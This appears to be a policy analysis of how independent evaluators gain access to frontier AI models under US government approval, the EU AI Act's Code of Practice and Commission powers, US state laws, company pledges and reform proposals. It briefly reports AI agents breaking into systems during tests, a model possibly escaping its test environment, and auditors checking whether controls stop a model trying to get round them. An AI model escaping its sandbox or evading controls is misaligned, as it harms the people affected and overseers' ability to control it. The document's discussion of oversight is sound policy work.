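UK AISI's American counterpart is much weaker, which makes the British fear of a review run only by the US government more serious. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report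 informally to a White House office.

The NSA is also involved in US testing and can probably do far more than CAISI to assess cyber capabilities, but its assessment process is classified. If only US agencies tested a model, the public might learn nothing about the results, whereas UK AISI has published many of its own.

### What is known about private evaluators

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, at about the time OpenAI's customers needed government approval to use the model. It is unclear whether METR needed approval too. It may have received the model before the White House made its request, or officials may have approved METR along with the first partners. OpenAI might also have treated testing as separate from the release and seen no need to ask for approval.

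Apollo also had early access to GPT-5.6. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe Apollo as one of the British organisations that grew up around UK AISI, so a connection to Britain evidently didn't rule out a private evaluator in June. But Apollo probably did most of its testing before the White House's request became public, so this is weak evidence about what officials would allow now.

In September, METR was testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, the same month that the White House reportedly wanted such models kept from UK AISI. METR also got results from unreleased models through its longer study of Anthropic, which ran from August to October.

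In its 9 September report on UK AISI's exclusion, Semafor also wrote that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute, presumably METR, that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. An American non-profit was gaining access to Anthropic while UK AISI, an allied government's institute, was losing some.

This fits the idea that nationality now matters more than official status, but METR and UK AISI differ in other ways. METR was studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, while UK AISI also tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, the White House's main worry. METR may also have waited for US agencies to finish with Opus 5.5, and could still have had its 10 days if the agencies started early enough.

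Public comments from these organisations don't settle the question. In the July discussion of Nardo's essay, the people who commented on access at METR, Redwood and Apollo discussed safeguards and confidentiality, and none of them blamed the government. Another participant warned that access to unreleased models might now require government approval, and called this extremely new, but gave no example.

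The effect on foreign staff is equally unclear, because none of the three organisations appears to have described one. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on 12 June, so an evaluator's American and foreign staff lost them at the same time. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, an American evaluator would have had to keep its foreign staff off the models. A team with four of its ten researchers on visas would have lost 40% of its labour on those models, and possibly the only person who knew how to run a particular test.

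Commerce partly dealt with this problem on 26 June, when it exempted the foreign employees of organisations on its Mythos 5 list. The exemption would not have helped an evaluator that wasn't on the list. Another order based on nationality could therefore disrupt a small international team more than a large infrastructure company, even if both were American.

### Will approval close outside access, or delay it?

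Nardo expected the government to make it increasingly hard for developers to release models, because of competition, security and favouritism towards particular companies. Nardo also thought it more likely than not that AI systems better than humans at AI research would not be widely available before developers reached superintelligence. On this view, each restriction may be temporary, but the reasons for restricting the next model will be stronger, and eventually officials will stop lifting the restrictions.

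Events since June look more like a delay. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's restricted preview lasted about 12. Despite the objection to expanding Mythos Preview, Anthropic still added more than twice as many organisations as it had first planned. The White House described its request about Britain as a matter of going first. CAISSI has few resources, which gives the US government a reason to let other testers in eventually.

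But a delay can hurt an evaluator almost as much as a refusal. Findings that arrive after a launch can't influence the decision to launch, and they may soon be out of date. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after 84 days. An evaluator that received the model 40 days after its launch and spent four weeks testing it would finish on day 68, only 16 days before the next version appeared.

Government approval also amounts to a delay only for models that eventually go on general sale. A restricted model like Mythos 5.1 has no public release to wait for, so an outsider without approval may never get it. Restricted models usually have the fewest safeguards and are the ones evaluators most need to test.

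The reported reversal also gives foreign evaluators little assurance of future access. The White House seems to have both made and withdrawn its request privately, so it could make another before the next launch. Even without a request, a developer could easily decide after what happened to Fable 5 that offering a new model to foreign testers wasn't worth the risk.

Government approval will therefore probably delay American evaluators who have good relationships with developers more often than it excludes them. Foreign institutes are in a weaker position, especially with models that never go on general sale. Small safety groups lose the least, since most of them already had no access to unreleased models, but they now have to persuade the government as well as the developer.

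## Does any law or promise oblige developers to admit outside evaluators?

The European Union has the strongest rules on outside evaluation. Most large developers have signed an EU code of practice that calls for outside testing, sometimes of a model version without safeguards. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to demand access to a model, though it isn't known to have done so. US state laws are weaker, and the promises developers made in September 2026 have no legal force.

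Even in Europe, no law gives any particular evaluator, such as METR or UK AISI, a right to access a developer's models.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable ones), including a duty to evaluate them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, sets out one way to do this. Under its Appendix 3.5, developers need independent outside evaluators as well as their own testers. The outside evaluators must have relevant expertise and good security, agree to protect confidential information, and not depend on the developer financially or answer to its management.

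Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on access. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

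Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it can show compliance in another way. It's debatable whether that has to involve outsiders. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. But the Act's article on evaluating these models doesn't mention outside evaluators, and the explicit requirement is in the Code. Meta could reasonably argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

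One of two exceptions lets signatories skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and creates no materially different risk. A new flagship model will rarely qualify, since developers build it to score higher. But the exception applies to each risk separately, so a model that has improved only at cyberattacks might need outside testing for cyber risks but not for biological ones.

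A developer could try to avoid the requirement by releasing many models, each only slightly better than the last. The Code makes this harder because the older model used for comparison must either have been on the market before July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment.

The other exception is for a developer that searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. It has to start the search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks. A large developer would struggle to use this exception for most risks, because METR, Apollo and several government institutes are available.

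### What "appropriate" leaves open

Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators should get, including access to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only version. This access is as deep as the white-box access Charnock and colleagues describe. Evaluators should also get earlier test results, enough computing power and enough time. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

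However, evaluators get the deeper kinds of access only "as appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the developer is the first to judge what is necessary.

A developer and an evaluator might disagree about whether measuring a model's cyber abilities requires removing its trained refusals as well as turning off the classifiers. The evaluator could argue that refusals also hide abilities. The Code partly supports the evaluator, because it requires testing to minimise the risk of underestimating the model and to match what a capable attacker could get out of it. The developer would have the better argument for leaving the refusals in if the test were of whether customers can trust the model's answers.

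Access to the helpful-only version is also qualified by the words "if it exists", so a developer that never trains one apparently doesn't have to make one for an evaluator. Under the Code, developers should also consider the security risks of deeper access, which gives them a defensible reason to offer less.

The time requirement is flexible too. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, after enforcement had begun. That is half the 20 days the Code suggests, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example of what suits most tests, METR used only five tasks, and Anthropic may have given another evaluator longer.

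Developers can't store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission if doing so would undermine the tests. Anthropic retains Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so it could need an evaluator's consent to retain traffic from their tests.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, should also know much more about access than the public does. Before putting a model on the EU market, the developer has to prepare a report that describes the access and resources its evaluators received, or explains why it had no evaluators. The office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late. The public gets a summary at most. The office may therefore already have the information missing from many of the "Unknown" entries in METR's and UK AISI's record of access.

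### Access after a model is released

Measure 3.5 of the Code could matter more to safety researchers. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it requires developers to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market and to the versions of those models with the fewest safeguards. This measure doesn't limit access to those versions with the words "as appropriate", though a model is exempt if it is similarly safe.

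Developers have to publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. They can't train on the test data without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings. Developers can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. METR's agreement with OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was much more restrictive, though METR did that work before the launch. It let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information.

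This measure could help with Fable 5's limits on AI development. The Code lists a model's ability to create or improve other AI systems as a possible source of loss of control, so an evaluator measuring that ability would have a good case for a version without the relevant classifier. Because the measure is for evaluating models, a researcher who only wants Fable as a coding assistant would not have a good case.

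Even the evaluator would still depend on Anthropic to select it, and "adequate" could mean three organisations or thirty.

### The Commission's own power

Article 92 of the EU AI Act also allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks in the EU. The Commission can appoint its own choice of independent evaluators, request access to the model, and fine a developer that doesn't provide it.

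Detailed rules for this came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and "all levels of access granted to employees". The developer must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, which would presumably rule out a classifier that blocks the test questions. The Commission can also have logging switched off where necessary to keep its tests confidential.

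Of these laws and promises, only this one directly addresses Nardo's model access gap, by explicitly allowing outsiders to ask for what a developer's staff have.

| | Code, before release | Code, after release | Commission evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers | Developer | Developer, using published criteria | Commission |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | As appropriate | Yes, for an adequate number of testers | If the Commission asks and the test needs it |
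| Access to the model's internals | As appropriate | Not listed | If the Commission asks and the test needs it |
| Legal force | Voluntary code | Voluntary code | Binding, with fines |

The Commission might have trouble finding experts, because when it judges their independence it must consider any contract they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR has worked under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which gives it useful experience but could also count against it. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, though, and the Commission can also draw on its own scientific panel.

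### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has only requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after gaining its enforcement powers. Some of them covered independent outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which notes that the office could evaluate a model if the answers were insufficient.

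In November Virkkunen said the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about break-ins by their agents during tests, including how many had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She mentioned investigations as a possible next step.

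It is unclear whether the AI Act covers those incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable, while a Commission official argued it could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission may have little power over a model that a developer keeps for its own staff.

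### Europe's wait for Mythos

Without a binding demand, the EU's access to models depended on what each developer chose to offer. By May 2026 the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the new powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

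PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) says Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access at the start of June. But on 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Most likely, Anthropic offered access, but the US export order of 12 June came before ENISA could use the model.

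The Commission responded by warning that the American controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026), and Virkkunen raised the matter with the Trump administration.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The EU had waited three months for the model. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which nobody outside the United States had access to.

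The Commission's new powers, which had taken effect five weeks earlier, may have encouraged Anthropic to agree. But the export order had also ended, and Anthropic had been trying to restore access for foreign partners anyway. There's no sign that the Commission ordered Anthropic to provide the model.

### American state laws

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so any American duty to admit outside evaluators has to come from the states. Illinois SB 315 has the strongest requirement, annual independent audits starting in 2028.

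An auditor might, however, only check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, which is possible with documents and interviews and without testing the model. If the plan promises a cyber test before every launch, the auditor could confirm that the test took place, but wouldn't find out if the developer had left the classifiers on and got a misleadingly low score. To catch that, the auditor would need at least the test transcripts, and preferably access to the model with its classifiers off.

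New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Outsiders can read these documents and perhaps use them to ask hard questions, but these requirements don't give them access to a model for testing.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have set up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Neither bill guarantees auditors access to a model without safeguards. But a certifying body under SB 813 could require that access before certifying a developer, and a developer that wanted the legal protection would have a strong reason to agree.

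### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

If the companies follow through, evaluators could get deep access to internal systems, which METR says the usual pre-launch tests lack. An evaluator working inside a company could examine how it monitors its models and stay long enough to see that monitoring applied to several of them.

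METR's investigation at OpenAI and its long study of Anthropic are precedents, but both began before the pledges, so they don't show that either company has kept its promise. Anthropic's heavy redactions in the second case also suggest that even very good access may leave the public with little to read.

It is unclear whether either company has since admitted evaluators under the pledge, which models they can use, or what they can publish. Those terms matter because an evaluator working on site through an ordinary account with the usual safeguards would have less useful access to the model than METR had from outside with its "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

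### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out.

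The auditor's job is to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is different from finding out what the model can do. The companies didn't promise the auditor a particular version of a model or a minimum time with it. A thorough auditor would probably want to see whether the controls stop a model that is trying to get round them, but a less thorough one could just review the company's records and sign off.

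Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to:

- form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026
- announce by the same day how they will put internal controls in place
- have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027
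- aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027

Two months after the signing, the companies were still agreeing on when to hire their auditors. Meeting the December deadline would show only that each had hired an auditor. The minimum standards aren't due until a month later, so an auditor who started immediately might have no agreed standard to audit against.

The company chooses the auditor, the auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was among those who doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, given the recent hacking incidents. According to WBOI, the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

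Still, the accord includes Meta, which never signed the EU Code. A board that has received an auditor's written warning will also find it harder to claim later that it didn't know.

### When Brussels and Washington disagree

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to face contradictory demands. Both had signed a European code that calls for outside testing before release, but the White House was reportedly asking them not to give UK AISI new models until American agencies had tested them.

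The Code requires outside evaluators, but they don't have to be European. Anthropic could therefore satisfy both demands by giving METR a new model and withholding it from every foreign institute. A European institute that Anthropic turned away could complain, but the Code gives it no right to be chosen.

A developer could also launch later, at its own expense, so that a European evaluator still had its 20 business days after American agencies had finished.

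The Commission and Washington would come into conflict if the Commission used its own power to demand a model that Washington wanted withheld. If Washington had only made a request, the legal position would be fairly clear, because the Commission's decision would be binding and the request wouldn't. But if the Commerce Department had issued another export order, the developer would have to break either European or American law, because neither overrides the other. The developer could apply for an American licence to supply the Commission, but the department would decide whether to grant one.

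No court is known to have dealt with a conflict between a US export order and a European duty to admit evaluators. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* pointed out the conflict in June, when the export order interfered with Anthropic's offer to ENISA. That offer was voluntary, so Anthropic broke no European duty by suspending it. The experts disagree in print about a more basic question, whether the AI Act applies before a model goes on the market.

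The Code's only allowance for foreign national security laws lets a developer redact its report to the AI Office where those laws require it. The parts on evaluators' access contain no similar exception, and a private request from the White House isn't a law. Developers also have to tell the AI Office whether input from governments influenced their decision to release a model. If they have done so properly, the office may know more about the September request than the press does.

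A developer might try to avoid the conflict by keeping the restricted model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. But this may not work if the developer sells a version with safeguards there. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, and under the Code, versions that differ in their safeguards count as one model. If Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are related in the same way, selling Fable 5.1 in Europe would oblige Anthropic to give some evaluators a version with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators could all be American, so only a demand from the Commission would force Anthropic to choose between the two governments.

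Developers would probably obey Washington. Anthropic turned off two models for everyone when the export order arrived, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after only a request. The Commission could impose fines in response, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the European market while it investigates. But Virkkunen has said that Europe needs these models to find weaknesses in its own technology, so banning one would deprive Europe of the access the Commission was seeking.

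## Which arrangements could keep independent access open under government approval?

No single arrangement would keep access open for every independent evaluator. The most useful change would probably be for the US government to include evaluators among the trusted partners that get the most capable models early, and to publish how it chooses them. The June 2026 executive order seems to allow this. But the developer would still have to agree, and another order like the one against Fable 5 could bar an evaluator's foreign staff from access.

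An evaluator may not get access to a model because the developer doesn't want to share it, someone doubts that the evaluator can keep it secure, the evaluator's staff are foreign nationals, or the government hasn't chosen that evaluator. Most proposals address only one or two of these obstacles.

### Nardo's ranking

Cleo Nardo considers closing the model access gap one of the top priorities for outside safety groups. Nardo has ranked ten ways to do it from most to least promising, but isn't confident in the order.

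1. Persuade developers' employees.
2. Persuade policymakers and the public.
3. Get each developer to adopt an access policy.
4. Set up an organisation to negotiate for outsiders.
5. Draft a policy that developers or governments could adopt.
6. Fix likely obstacles in advance, such as weak security.
7. Buy computing power and trade it for access.
8. Create "pseudo-employees".
9. Trade datasets and techniques for access.
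10. Give the public every model that a developer's staff can use.

Outsiders have usually got special access through individual employees or small teams, so persuading employees comes first. Nardo suggests that a group write a two-page memo explaining how its work helps the company, which a sympathetic employee can forward. This won't work for a group looking for evidence of recklessness. Such a group would do better to tell the public and policymakers that developers need outside checks, because a developer that chooses its own testers might choose friendly or incompetent ones.

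Nardo doesn't think any of the ten arrangements is great, mainly because developers could easily break their agreements. The one that might last longest is buying computing power. An outsider that owned a billion-dollar data centre could refuse to rent it to any developer that didn't share its best internal models. But few outsiders could afford a data centre that size, and owning one wouldn't secure access if the government prohibited the deal.

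Fixing obstacles in advance ranks low because they change quickly. Within months, the main obstacle shifted from security to critical infrastructure and then to citizenship. But senior employees at developers told Nardo that fixing obstacles in advance was the best of these options. They may know what their security teams will ask for, but developers haven't published a standard that outsiders could work towards.

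### A published policy and a shared negotiator

As Nardo understands it, an employee who wants to give an outsider special access currently has to negotiate a one-off arrangement inside the company. An access policy would set out who can get access, to which model versions, and on what terms. The developer could change the policy at any time, but not silently. Staff might also apply it by default to new models, so outsiders wouldn't have to start again each time.

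Companies that signed the EU's code of practice already have to publish how they choose evaluators for models on the market. A broader policy could also cover unreleased models and researchers who want to use a model as a tool. Nardo argues that the code already covers some of this, because signatories promise evaluators adequate resources and the developer's best model could count as one. That reading stretches the code's wording, since the resources it lists are things like computing power and engineering support.

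A published policy could also make access worse. The developer would want rules that look impartial, and no one can consistently apply a rule like "organisations trying to make the future go well". It might therefore choose a narrower rule and turn away a small group that an employee would otherwise have helped.

A shared negotiator would help small groups that don't know whom to ask for access. It would learn each developer's rules, build contacts and help clients overcome obstacles, for example by hiring security consultants. Nardo likes the idea but thinks it may be premature, partly because researchers often have better personal connections than a new organisation would. The negotiator could also approach officials on its clients' behalf. But even if the government put the negotiator on a list of approved organisations, its clients might not be allowed to use the model.

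### Pseudo-employees

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested that developers create a class of "pseudo-employees" with no equity who stay fairly separate from the company. As Nardo describes it, they could have a company laptop and access to the offices, internal messages and the same models as ordinary staff. *Let's have more partial insiders* argues that companies choose to tie such access to employment and could separate the two, though it concedes that this would complicate security.

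This arrangement deals well with doubts about an evaluator's security because the model stays on the developer's systems. It has precedents in Greenblatt's work as a contractor at Anthropic in 2024 and in the banking regulators who work full-time inside some banks.

The pseudo-employee arrangement wouldn't suit many people. Nardo guesses that a developer might accept pseudo-employees up to about 5% of its workforce, or 250 people at a company of 5,000. Each pseudo-employee could probably work with only one developer and would have to sign a strict confidentiality agreement.

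OpenAI began something similar on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to embed them as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will get selected unreleased models, training checkpoints and monitoring systems, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

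This is far better than a week of testing through an API, but assessors still have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

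Pseudo-employees would also have little protection against government restrictions. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a foreign pseudo-employee would have lost access too. Pseudo-employees might not need a place on a trusted-partner list, since the developer could argue that it hadn't released the model to anyone outside the company, but officials might not accept that argument.

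### Vetting evaluators in advance

Under advance vetting, an evaluator would pass a single check of its security and independence, then receive each new model. Hurel and colleagues recommend some of the measures this would need, including common security controls, shared definitions of access levels and access that expires. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could also make them less dependent on developers.

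For models under the executive order, vetted evaluators would also need to become trusted partners. Testing could plausibly count as the "secure innovation" that the order is meant to promote, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the criteria for choosing approved organisations were still unpublished in August. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, so a non-profit evaluator would face many competitors.

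Mingyan Liu proposes a remedy in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo on strengthening the order. The standards agency NIST would consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, take public comments and publish criteria for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a partner should:

- have contributed significantly to a critical infrastructure sector and have a specific use for early access
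- be able to keep the model secure
- produce a security benefit that matches the commercial advantage it gains
- oversee and log its use of the model

An organisation that does business with the developer could still be chosen, but not because of that relationship. The memo estimates that writing the criteria would cost $2.5 million.

METR could probably meet the last three criteria but would struggle with the first, because it studies AI models and doesn't protect power grids or banks. If the criteria were published unchanged, they might make its exclusion official. But they are only suggestions, and evaluators could use the comment period to ask for a category of their own. A rule admitting organisations that find dangerous flaws in the models themselves would do more for independent testing than anything else in the memo.

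Liu's other proposal would help independent evaluators less than it sounds. The NSA now helps write the classified benchmark and decides which models pass it. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would assign the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A developer would give its model directly to one of these centres, which would test it in isolation and send the government a classified report. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

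The centres have cleared staff and secure facilities, and developers don't fund them. Liu prefers them to CAISI because CAISI has too little money to test many models within 30 days. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year. Using the centres would give the NSA a second opinion, though not a fully independent one, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. METR, Apollo and Redwood would get nothing from the arrangement, and neither would the public, since the reports would be secret.

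### Testing at the same time as the government

Another option is to give a private evaluator the model on the same day the government gets it. In the hypothetical calendar above, the evaluator would then have 32 business days before release, compared with 10 for a trusted partner.

This could take the developer little extra work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. For those models, a suitable version already exists. The private evaluator could test for things the government may not cover, such as scheming, and publish what it finds. If the evaluator and the government disagreed about a model's cyber abilities, that would be a useful warning that one of them had missed something.

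Officials could object that a leak would do the most damage in the first 30 days, because nobody has yet used the model to fix vulnerable systems. The evaluator could reduce that risk by working in the same secure environment as the government's testers, but then officials could see its tests and perhaps restrict what it published. Simultaneous testing by UK AISI would go against the White House's reported request in September that American agencies go first.

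Simultaneous testing doesn't help an evaluator get chosen. It only makes the access more useful to those who have already been accepted.

### The Atlantic Council's three reforms

The Atlantic Council wants to make it harder for the government to shut off a model suddenly. Its first proposal is that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, and that Congress put them into law. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw has to be, how much notice the developer gets and how it can appeal. In June, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. A few days' notice would at least let an evaluator finish its tests and save the results.

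Under the second reform, Congress would define each agency's job. CAISI would evaluate models, CISA would supply threat information, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could impose a restriction only after CAISI had made a written finding. The Atlantic Council prefers CAISI to the NSA because a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent, but admits that CAISI would need to grow. Private evaluators might find CAISI easier to work with than an intelligence agency, though the proposal doesn't give them a role.

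The third reform covers emergencies. Before making a company suspend public access to a model, the government would have to find in writing that the model was causing broad and ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The time limit alone wouldn't have helped in June, because Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 only 19 days after the order. The requirement to show ongoing harm might have prevented the order, since the government disclosed no specific threat. Officials would probably reply that they can't always wait for harm to begin. One official told Politico that the White House had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls.

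These reforms would protect evaluators who already use a public model, including those with foreign staff. They would do little for access to unreleased models and wouldn't stop the White House from privately asking a developer to limit a launch. De Mooy points to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill that includes independent audits and security testing. It might do more for outside testers if it passed and gave auditors access to the models themselves.

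### Legal protection for good-faith research

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Software companies often make such promises to security researchers. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI developers to do the same.

Developers' terms of service often prohibited outside safety research. Someone who tried to jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude to see whether it endangered national security could lose their account or face legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of seven major developers offered researchers comprehensive protection. This was more than a year after many AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.

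The EU's code has since created a partial safe harbour by barring its signatories from retaliating against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings. The RUSI taskforce has also suggested liability waivers. A general safe harbour would protect people no developer had selected, including academics with ordinary accounts.

A safe harbour would let outside researchers try to break the safeguards on a public model, but it wouldn't give them a model without safeguards. Such testing has become riskier for other users since June 2026, when Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards led to the export order. A safe harbour would have protected Amazon's researchers from Anthropic, but it wouldn't have protected Anthropic's other users from the government's reaction. Researchers who expect a similar reaction may hesitate to report a flaw.

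### How the proposals compare

The table shows how much each proposal would help a private evaluator facing a given obstacle. These are judgements about the proposals as described, most of which are untested.

| Proposal | Developer unwilling | Security in doubt | Foreign staff | Not on the government's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published access policy | Partly | Partly, by stating the standard | No | No |
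| Pseudo-employees | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Shared negotiator | Partly | Partly | No | Perhaps |
| Advance vetting and trusted-partner status | No | Yes | Only if the approval covers them | Yes |
| Simultaneous testing | No | No | No | No |
| Safe harbour | Public models only | Public models only | No | Public models only |
| Federal research centres as assessors | No | No | No | No |
| Published partner criteria | No | Partly, by stating the standard | No | Only if evaluators qualify |
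| Atlantic Council reforms | No | No | Partly, for public models | No |

Foreign staff are the hardest problem, because few of the proposals address nationality. The simplest fix would be to follow Commerce's letter of 26 June, which let foreign employees of the listed organisations use Mythos 5. A government that approved METR could approve its whole staff at the same time. A foreign institute such as UK AISI would need a separate agreement between governments.

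An unwilling developer is nearly as hard to deal with, since most of the proposals depend on its consent. A voluntary policy can make a refusal embarrassing but can't prevent it. The European Commission's power to demand access to a model is stronger than anything in the table, but it belongs to the Commission, not to an evaluator.

### Why officials might keep the list short

Each additional organisation with early access gives thieves another target. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this, though it wants clearer rules for joining. If 100 organisations have a model and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.5%. Adding five evaluators with the same risk raises it to about 10%, an increase that seems small enough to justify independent testing.

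But evaluators may be riskier than a typical partner, because they want versions with fewer safeguards and run experiments that can go wrong. If each of the five had a 1% chance of a leak, the total chance of a leak would rise to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they are a reason for officials to worry more about which evaluators they admit than about how many. UK AISI's accident in July shows that even a well-funded government institute can lose control of a test.

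Officials also want defenders to fix their systems before attackers get the model. An evaluator doesn't help much with that, so a hospital network may have a better claim if places are scarce. But evaluators and hospitals don't obviously need to compete for the same places, since a separate list of five or ten evaluators would hardly slow the defenders down.

### Would a chosen evaluator stay independent?

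Evaluators already have a reason not to upset developers, and if the government also chose them, they would have a reason not to upset officials. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that model reviews and export controls, which could serve safety, could also be used to discipline companies that officials consider noncompliant. In that case, an evaluator might hesitate to report that a disfavoured company's model was safe or that a favoured company's model was dangerous.

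Secrecy would make this hard to detect, and an evaluator dropped from a secret list might not learn why. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with reviews of drugs and vehicles, which leave records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine.

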